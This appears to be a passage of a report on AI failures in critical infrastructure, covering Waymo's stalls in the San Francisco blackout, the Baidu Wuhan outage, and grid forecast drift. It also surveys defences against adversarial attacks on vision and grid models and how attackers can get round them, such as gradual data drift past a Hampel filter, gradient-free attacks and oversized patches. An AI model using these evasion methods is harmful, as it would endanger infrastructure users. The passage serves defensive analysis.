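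Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the area affected by San Francisco's December power outage. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each lasted at least two minutes. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. Waymo also said in a filing to the state regulator that, without reviewing each stop, it could not be certain that the car had needed help to proceed.

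The effect on emergency services is clearer. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. Robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The power failure had therefore disrupted the roads and then hindered the people dealing with the original fault. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, acknowledged in its filing that city records cannot fully show the effect on emergency response.

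City staff also struggled to reach Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Mass Transit (2026) reports that the mayor was texting Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire engine at 5:46 p.m., and the company paused its service at 6 p.m.

Asking for confirmation at a dark junction is sensible for one car but disastrous when several hundred do it at once, and a regulator who tested one vehicle would have had no reason to fail it. The fallback depended on people outside the blackout. Their equipment presumably still worked, but they had too many cars to help at the same time.

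### What changed afterwards

Wang reports that Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional power cut, so that cars at dark signals do not need to contact remote staff. The company also told the city that it had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to disclose how many cars each remote worker handles or when it would have more capacity, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the next emergency would go better.

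Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). An earthquake would be a harder test than the power cut because it could damage roads and mobile networks at the same time. In the same article, Missy Cummings, who studies autonomous systems at George Mason University, asks for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures.

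California has focused on response times. New rules from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds (CBS News, *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*). The state will also fine companies whose robotaxis block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). Thirty minutes is a long time during a fire, and the rule may not cover a fire engine stuck for 20 minutes, though it would cover a delay like the ambulance's.

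### Other robotaxi failures in 2026

On 31 March at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Some passengers stayed in their cars for nearly two hours, partly because they were afraid to get out into traffic.

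The authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences and ordered local governments to review safety, as The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports. They gradually resumed issuing licences after the review ended in late June, but neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause of the outage by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). A column on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says without citing a source that the cars stopped where they were because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud service. If that is the cause, a draft national standard described in the column addresses it directly by requiring a car to handle the situation itself when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

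Heavy traffic after the 4 July fireworks also stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its Bay Area service during heavy rain on 18 November. Waymo had tracked the storm and cut its fleet beforehand, but one car still blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere. Two stuck cars are a much smaller problem than 1,593 stoppages, but the storm was also easier to predict than a substation fire.

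The day before the flood, the DMV had banned Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*) because its robotaxis had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). These cars kept going when they should have stopped, so a rule that simply made them more willing to proceed would prevent needless stops but make this problem worse.

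Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in the city. This is the company's own comparison, and it covers crashes, not the kind of disruption seen in the blackout. A fleet can be safer than human drivers on an ordinary day and still block a city during a blackout, because its cars, unlike human drivers, all wait for the same 70 people.

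### Forecast error and drift on the grid

Electricity forecasts go wrong most often when the weather or demand is unlike anything in the training data. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 American states and Washington, D.C., uses neural networks among its forecasting methods. For 23 December 2022, when a severe winter storm arrived, it forecast a peak demand of about 127,000 megawatts. The actual peak was about 136,000, roughly 7% higher. Temperatures had fallen very fast just before a holiday weekend, and there were few past examples of that combination for a model to learn from.

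The missing 9,000 megawatts is about the output of nine large nuclear reactors, but failures at power stations mattered more. By the next morning, about 47,000 megawatts of PJM's generating capacity was out of service, much of it because of the cold or a lack of gas. PJM still avoided cutting off customers. An excellent forecast would have given PJM more time to prepare, but it would not have got the frozen plants running.

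Drift lasts longer than that one bad day. Suppose a forecast's daily errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts. A new data centre then adds a constant 60 megawatts that the model doesn't account for. An error of 60 megawatts looks normal on any single day. But over 30 days, independent errors should average out to within about 18 megawatts of zero (100/√30), so an average of 60 is a clear sign that something has changed. This test is very easy to run, but it takes weeks and doesn't show whether the cause is a new data centre or someone slowly corrupting the data.

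Data centres can also disconnect from the grid suddenly. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led many of them to switch to backup supplies, which cut demand on the grid by about 1,500 megawatts almost at once, according to a review by NERC. A model that predicts demand from the weather and the time of day cannot predict such a drop.

No one appears to have publicly attributed a major grid failure to an AI model. European investigators blamed uncontrolled voltage rises for the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The absence of AI from such reports is only mildly reassuring, because many newer AI tools still only advise operators, and investigators might record a bad forecast as a shortage of reserves.

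### Should security rules cover accidents?

People who want one set of rules for accidents and attacks argue that an attacker can deliberately trigger a known weakness. In 2023 activists in San Francisco stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. They didn't need access to the software; they only had to know that the cars would stop when something unexpected happened. Similarly, someone who had read about the December blackout would know that turning off enough traffic signals might also block the streets. A student who wanted armed police at a school could experiment with objects that look like guns to a camera.

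Changes that prevent accidents can make attacks easier. Retraining a forecasting model on recent data corrects drift, but it gives an attacker a regular chance to poison the model. Waymo's new system for telling its whole fleet about a power cut removes the queue for remote help, but an intruder who took over the system could mislead every car at once. If separate teams handle safety and security, each could approve its part of such a change without noticing the problem it creates for the other.

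The fallback is also often the same with or without an attacker, and staff usually have to act before they know the cause. Control room operators who distrust a forecast need an older method to go back to, whether an attack or a heatwave caused the problem, and a city has to move stalled cars in either case.

Those who argue for treating accidents and attacks separately first point out that accidents are easier to predict. If a camera mistakes one harmless object in 10,000 for a gun, the operator can estimate next year's false alarms from the number of objects the camera scans. But an attacker who finds one such object can show it to the camera every day, so the average error rate is almost useless for estimating the risk of attack.

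Accidents and attacks also require different responses. After an accident, the priority is usually to restore service and publish the cause so that others can avoid it. After an attack, investigators need the logs untouched, and publishing a flaw before suppliers have fixed it could help the next attacker. If a cybersecurity agency also received every false alarm, it would soon have more reports than it could read. In the camera example with 200,000 passers-by, one site would send it 200 false alarms a day.

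Existing rules differ on whether to treat accidental failures and attacks together. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in a single duty, while carmakers have one standard for AI failures and another for attacks. The argument for a shared approach is strongest for fallbacks and for the first hours of an incident, when nobody knows the cause. It is much weaker for estimating risk, because past accident counts are a poor guide to what an attacker could do.

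OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026), an automatically written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes the Wuhan incident as a malfunction that harmed critical infrastructure. The police called it a "system failure", which could mean a software bug, a lost connection or an intrusion. Each would require a different repair, so without an explanation of the cause, other companies with similar fleets cannot tell which repair to make.

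## Which defences carry over, and what each sector must change

Operators can make a model harder to fool, check its inputs before it uses them, or compare its output with other evidence. Most of these defences slow the system down or make it less accurate when it is not under attack. Researchers have tested many of them on small photographs, which are a poor substitute for street-camera video and a worse one for power-grid measurements.

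### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training attacks a model while it learns. For each training input *x* with correct answer *y*, an algorithm searches for the small change *δ* that increases the model's error the most, and the model learns to answer correctly in spite of it. Training looks for the weights *θ* that minimise:

average over (*x*, *y*) of the largest *L*(*f*θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*) with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

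*L* measures the error, and *ε* is the largest change the designer prepares for. The repeated searches make training much slower. Savva, Demirel and colleagues (2026) add in *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)* that the protection weakens when engineers compress a model from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, as they often must to fit it into a small device.

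*Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) gives early test results from GuardAI, the European project on AI in drones, vehicles and mobile networks. A strong attack cut the accuracy of a classifier of small photographs from 93.8% to zero. Adversarial training raised accuracy under that attack to 54.2% but lowered it to 86.0% on unaltered photographs. The adversarially trained model was only 7.2% accurate under another attack, for which the size of a change to a photograph is measured differently.

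The procedure therefore carries over between sectors, but the resistance it produces does not. A utility would have to train its model on false readings that agree with one another, and a carmaker on altered signs. Printed patches are especially hard to train against. According to *IPG* (2025), a patch can appear in so many places in a picture that generating a new one at every training step is impractical for object detectors. An operator who buys a finished model usually can't retrain it and depends on the supplier.

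### Cleaning the input

Purification tries to remove the attack from the model's input without changing the model. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, adds random noise to a picture and then removes it step by step, ideally removing the attacker's changes too. GuardAI's version, VisionGuard, skips most of the steps. Pikoulis and colleagues timed it on a small computer of the kind used in robots and drones. The accuracy figures below are for small photographs.

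| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, strong attack | Added time, small picture | Added time, larger picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 0% | None | None |
| Adversarial training | 86.0% | 54.2% | None | None |
| Standard diffusion | 87.2% | 83.1% | 4.7 s | 214 s |
| VisionGuard | 89.8% | 82.4% | 0.22 s | 7.6 s |
| VisionGuard, smaller model | 80.6% | 63.6% | 0.14 s | 3.1 s |

Even the fastest version is far too slow for driving, because a car at 60 km/h travels about 52 metres in the 3.1 seconds it takes. Police searching recorded footage could wait that long. On aerial photographs, VisionGuard raised accuracy under the same attack from zero to 63% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 87% to 71%. An operator who left it running would accept that loss all the time to protect against an attack that might never happen.

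Another of VisionGuard's scores probably makes it look more robust than it is. Against an attack designed to get past purification, it was still 78% accurate on the larger pictures, compared with 56% for standard diffusion. Pikoulis and colleagues attribute the difference to VisionGuard hiding the gradients that the attack relies on, but an attacker can do without gradients by trying random changes and keeping the ones that work.

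GuardAI's LightPure suits cars better. It cleans images before another model marks out the road and lane lines, and it handles 17 frames a second, or about one for each metre travelled at 60 km/h. The team still plans to test it against stronger attacks and on more driving data.

### Finding and removing patches

Other defences look for a printed patch and blank it out before the picture reaches the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven patch defences on pictures of people, using 94 types of patch and eleven detectors. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision was 31%. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 77% on average and 56% in its worst case. PAD did almost as well on average but took about 30 seconds per picture.

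NutNet also made one detector, YOLOv7, slightly worse (64%, against 65% without it), so a buyer has to test a defence together with the detector it will protect. Measuring how well a defence finds patches is not enough, because NAPGuard located them most accurately but NutNet did more to restore the detection of people. In Zheng and colleagues' photographs of printed patches, taken at 3, 6 and 9 metres, the defences did worst when the patch roughly faced the camera. Attackers who designed their patches around a known defence could often get past it.

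Any such test needs a blank patch for comparison, because covering part of a small object can lower a detector's precision even without a computed pattern. In GuardAI's aerial pictures, plain grey squares placed over objects cut average precision from 99% to 17%, about as much as squares of random pixels did.

### What a certificate covers

All of these defences could fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's answer.

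The best-known method is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that this label cannot change as long as the attacker's change is smaller than:

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

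Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*A is the probability of the most common label and *p*B that of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve. With *σ* = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, *R* is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The formula measures a change to a picture by squaring the change to each pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root. A colour picture 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 values, which usually run from 0 to 1. With *R* at 0.64, an attacker could alter every value by 0.0016, too little to see, and the label would stay the same. The guarantee also covers changing one value by 0.5, but not two, since √(0.5² + 0.5²) is 0.71. A patch 32 pixels square covers 2% of the picture but contains 3,072 values. If each changes by 0.5, the measured change is 27.7, which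 is 43 times the certified limit.

Running the classifier more often doesn't close that gap. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) notes that nobody can calculate *p*A exactly, because there are infinitely many noisy copies, so the system must estimate it from a sample. Even if 1,000 copies all give the same label, 99.9% confidence supports only a *p*A of 0.993 and an *R* of 1.23. If all 100,000 copies in a larger sample agree, *R* rises to 1.9. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that the standard method gives no certificate when *p*A may be below 0.5.

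Power systems have far fewer inputs than pictures, but they have a similar problem. Grid voltages normally stay within a few per cent of their usual value, so noise of 0.5 would obscure them. With noise of 1% and the same probabilities, *R* is 0.013. An attacker who altered 39 voltage readings by 1% each would make a total change of 0.062, almost five times *R*.

Certificates for patches instead rely on blanking out one part of the picture at a time, with enough masks that at least one hides the whole patch. For a picture 224 pixels wide and a patch up to 32 pixels wide, 36 overlapping masks of 64 pixels are enough. If the classifier gives the same label under all 36, the patch can't be responsible for it, because one of the masks hid the patch completely. But no mask of that size could cover a patch 80 pixels wide, so the guarantee would not hold. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation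 this approach needs and leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work.

According to *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), researchers commonly certify defences against patches that cover about 2% of the picture, including on German traffic signs. If a sign 75 centimetres wide filled the picture, a patch of that size would be a single sticker about 11 centimetres across. The guarantee would not cover several stickers or a poster the size of the sign.

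### Checks against physics and time

A system can also reject inputs that couldn't be true. Grid software compares readings with the equations for power flow, and a car can compare its estimated position with the lane markings. If two cameras 2 kilometres apart identify the same pedestrian within a minute, at least one match is wrong. Each check depends on facts about one sector, so engineers can share the idea across sectors but have to write separate rules for each.

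Checks for sudden changes over time carry over more easily. A Hampel filter, for example, takes the median *m* of the latest few readings and their median distance from it, *d*, and flags a new reading if it is more than about 4.4 × *d* from *m*. Suppose the last seven readings are 100, 101, 99, 100, 102, 100 and 150. The median is 100 and *d* is 1, so the filter flags 150. If the readings instead rise steadily from 100 to 106, the median is 103 and *d* is 2. The newest reading is only 3 from the median, so it passes, as will later readings if the rise stays steady. An attacker can therefore avoid the check by changing the data gradually.

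In GuardAI's tests on a 5G network, simple statistical filters consistently beat the machine-learning detectors at finding floods of connection requests, but they did less well when traffic stayed abnormal without a sharp jump. Pikoulis and colleagues recommend using both. Statistical filters need little computing power, which suits a substation, and utilities have streams of measurements for them to check. But the 5G results don't show how well the filters would work on power data.

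### A second sensor

A thermal camera can help when someone fools an ordinary one. When both cameras detect the same object, GuardAI's system uses the thermal camera's detection. It also keeps any detection made by only one camera. Pikoulis and colleagues tested the system on aerial pictures of vehicles, with random noise added to both the thermal and ordinary images.

| Input | Detections that were correct | Vehicles found | Overall score |
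|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | 60% | 60% | 20.3 |
| Thermal camera | 66% | 91% | 27.5 |
| Both | 52% | 93% | 28.4 |

The thermal camera alone did almost as well as the pair. With the ordinary camera added, the system found two more vehicles in every hundred, but nearly half of its detections were false. That might suit a search for survivors, but it would not suit a police control room. A patch designed to work on both cameras also defeated the combined system. Savva and colleagues give lower scores with noise, 16.2 for the ordinary camera and 20.9 for both. They report that without noise, the second camera raised the score from 39.9 to 53.3.

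GuardAI is also developing a way to check a car's satellite position by matching its view of the road to satellite photographs. On recorded drives, the method reduced a starting error of 15 metres by about a fifth, one of 10 metres by half and one of 8 metres by two thirds. The remaining errors, from almost 3 to 12 metres, are too large to keep a car in its lane. The method also needs a rough position to choose the photograph. If that position comes from the satellite receiver and has been falsified by a large enough distance, the method would choose the wrong photograph.

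A cheaper defence is to run two models on the same image. GuardAI compares the box that a detector draws around an object with the label that a second model gives to the pixels inside it. The two often disagree on attacked images. However, the team hasn't yet tested attacks that try to fool both models consistently, which it considers the most critical next step. The models are also less independent than two sensors, because both receive the same altered image.

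### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A model can flag inputs that are unlike its training data without having to identify an attack. Evidential deep learning does this by giving each possible label a score that grows with the evidence for it. The uncertainty is the number of labels divided by the sum of the scores. With three labels and scores of 28, 1 and 1, the uncertainty is 3/30, or 0.1. *AEGIS* (2026) uses this method on camera images so that a person can review the ones with high uncertainty.

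An attack can produce strong evidence for the wrong label, so GuardAI's researchers added a check called C-EDL. It makes several versions of the input that should all have the same label and measures how much the evidence differs between them. If the evidence differs, C-EDL reduces all the scores by the same proportion. When the scores fall to a fifth of their size, the same label still leads by the same ratio, but the uncertainty rises to 0.5 and the system can decline to answer.

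Under the strongest attacks on images of handwritten digits, the standard evidential method accepted more than 60% of inputs, while C-EDL accepted fewer than 20%. GuardAI (2026) reports a reduction of "up to 90%" in the share of attacked inputs that the model still accepts. This figure is relative, so falls from 50% to 5% and from 10% to 1% would both count as 90%.

GUIDE, another method from the project, accepted at most 5% of attacked pictures in tests on larger collections. But it accepted only about 87% of ordinary ones, and the effect of rejecting the other 13% would depend on the sector. A utility that makes a forecast every hour would have about three a day to review, which is manageable. A camera that checks 200,000 passers-by would refer 26,000 to staff, or 1,300 hours of work at three minutes each. A car that processes 30 frames a second would lose about four of them, which would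 hardly matter if they were scattered but could be dangerous if they all came as a pedestrian stepped out.

The method also helps when nobody is attacking, since a heatwave or heavy snow can be unfamiliar too. It will probably do worse against false grid data that resemble a normal day.

### Signed measurements and video

A camera or meter can digitally sign each frame or reading with a secret key stored in the device. The receiver checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the data on the way. A timestamp or sequence number inside the signed message stops an attacker from sending yesterday's recording as today's.

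All three sectors can use the same cryptography, but each must issue, protect and replace keys for thousands of devices. If an old meter lacks the computing power to sign its readings, a gateway can sign them instead, though this leaves the wire between the two unprotected. Signatures work well against injected video and altered readings, but they don't protect against an adversarial shirt or a laser aimed at a lidar.

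### Laboratory assumptions and working systems

Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO explain why defences that work in research often don't reach infrastructure. Researchers typically run repeatable experiments offline, on a system with clear boundaries, and often with full access to the model. Operators run their systems continuously, have few chances to test, depend on old equipment and suppliers' closed models, and can't tolerate many false alarms. A defence is hard for them to use if it needs frequent retraining, a lot of labelled data or permission to intervene automatically. Adversarial training requires retraining too often for many operators, whereas a filter on incoming readings needs no access to the model.

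They propose five criteria for judging whether a defence would be useful in service:

- **Detection-to-containment latency:** the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until the operator has contained it.
- **Explainability and interpretability:** whether staff can tell if they should trust, override or stop using the output.
- **Adversarial robustness:** whether the system stays safe when an attacker combines methods, such as poisoned data and a dishonest insider.
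- **Supply-chain risk mitigation:** whether the operator can trace each component and quickly go back to an earlier version.
- **Incident response:** whether staff can isolate the model, preserve the evidence and keep the service running.

The latency criterion includes the time staff take to respond as well as the time software takes to detect an attack. Suppose software flags a false forecast in one second, but staff need four minutes to check the weather data, ten to get approval and five to load the older forecast. Containment takes about 19 minutes, and a detector twice as fast would save only half a second. A car must be designed to avoid nearly all of this delay.

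Thapa and colleagues wrote the criteria for language models, AI agents and other general-purpose systems, so applying them to face matchers and load forecasts extends their scope. The researchers drew the criteria from published work, not from trials at working sites, and say the criteria are not a complete compliance framework. The criteria also include no numerical limits, which would need to vary by use, since nineteen minutes might be acceptable for tomorrow's forecast but disastrous for a model that controls voltage.

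### Adapting the framework to each sector

The figure for the grid in this table comes from NERC's operating standards, and the one for transport is simple arithmetic.

| | Power grids | Camera networks | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to react | Up to 30 minutes between network assessments; seconds once a fault spreads | Usually enough for an officer to compare two faces | A fraction of a second; a car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres every second |
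| Independent evidence to check the model against | Protected meters, a second weather service | An officer's own comparison, a thermal camera, a card at a door | Radar, lidar, lane markings, the road authority's sensors |
| Who can alter the input | Someone who has broken into a network, meter or weather service | Anyone passing the camera | Anyone at the roadside, or with a suitable transmitter |
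| Safe state | No complete stop; older software, more reserve or manual control | Staff watch without AI alerts; switching off ends the service | Stop in a safe place without blocking emergency vehicles |
| How fast a model can be replaced | At once if the old software is still running; otherwise after tests away from the live grid | As soon as the supplier has an update and the police have rechecked its error rates | Downloads can be quick, but safety tests have to come first |
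| Who bears the harm | Customers, especially those who rely on electrical medical equipment | People wrongly stopped, and victims if the system misses an attacker | Passengers, other road users, people waiting for an ambulance |

A car can stop safely only in the right place, and a power grid can't stop at all. Grid operators can cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied, but those outages are part of the harm they are trying to prevent. A camera is physically the easiest of the three to switch off, but surveillance then stops. An attacker who makes the police distrust a camera, for example by triggering a flood of false alerts, may gain as much as one who hides from it.

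A system should therefore switch to its fallback more readily when the fallback costs less, and a single threshold would be wrong for most sectors. If switching costs *F* and staying with a misled model would cost *H*, switching makes sense when the chance that the model is misled exceeds *F*/*H*. Suppose a false forecast would cost a utility $1 million. If the fallback is $20,000 of extra reserve, the utility should switch once the chance exceeds 2%. If the fallback is cutting off customers at a cost of $400,000, it should wait until the chance exceeds 40%.

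### Common controls and sector controls

Four controls can be nearly the same in every sector. An inventory would list each model's version, supplier, host and data sources, what it can command and who can switch it off. Supplier terms would require notice of changes and a way to restore the previous version. Access rules would give each model its own identity and only the permissions it needs. Incident reports would record the model's version, inputs, output and the time of any switch to a fallback, and would allow "unknown" as a cause. Thapa and colleagues warn that records of where a component came from don't prove that it behaves safely, so an inventory can't replace testing.

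Each sector must set its own threat model, test, threshold and fallback. GuardAI is building a tool that recommends defences according to the threat and the setting. Sheh and Stanley want NIST's planned profile to help operators tailor their requirements to old equipment, scattered sites and limited resources.

A grid company should assume that an attacker can make false readings agree with one another. It should test its system by altering readings and weather data together and checking whether the resulting plan still supplies every customer. It can base the threshold on its available reserve, and its staff should practise running the older forecast.

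A police force should test its AI system against printed patterns, blank patches and masks at the distances and angles of its own cameras. It should set separate limits for false alerts and missed people, and measure both error rates for each ethnic group. If the system fails, staff will have to watch and search the video themselves, so the force needs enough of them to cover the most important cameras.

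A robotaxi company should test its cars against hidden signs, false signs and false positions at normal road speeds, and score whether the car drove safely over the whole approach. It has to weigh needless braking against missed pedestrians when it sets the threshold. It also has to test the fallback while hundreds of cars use it at once.
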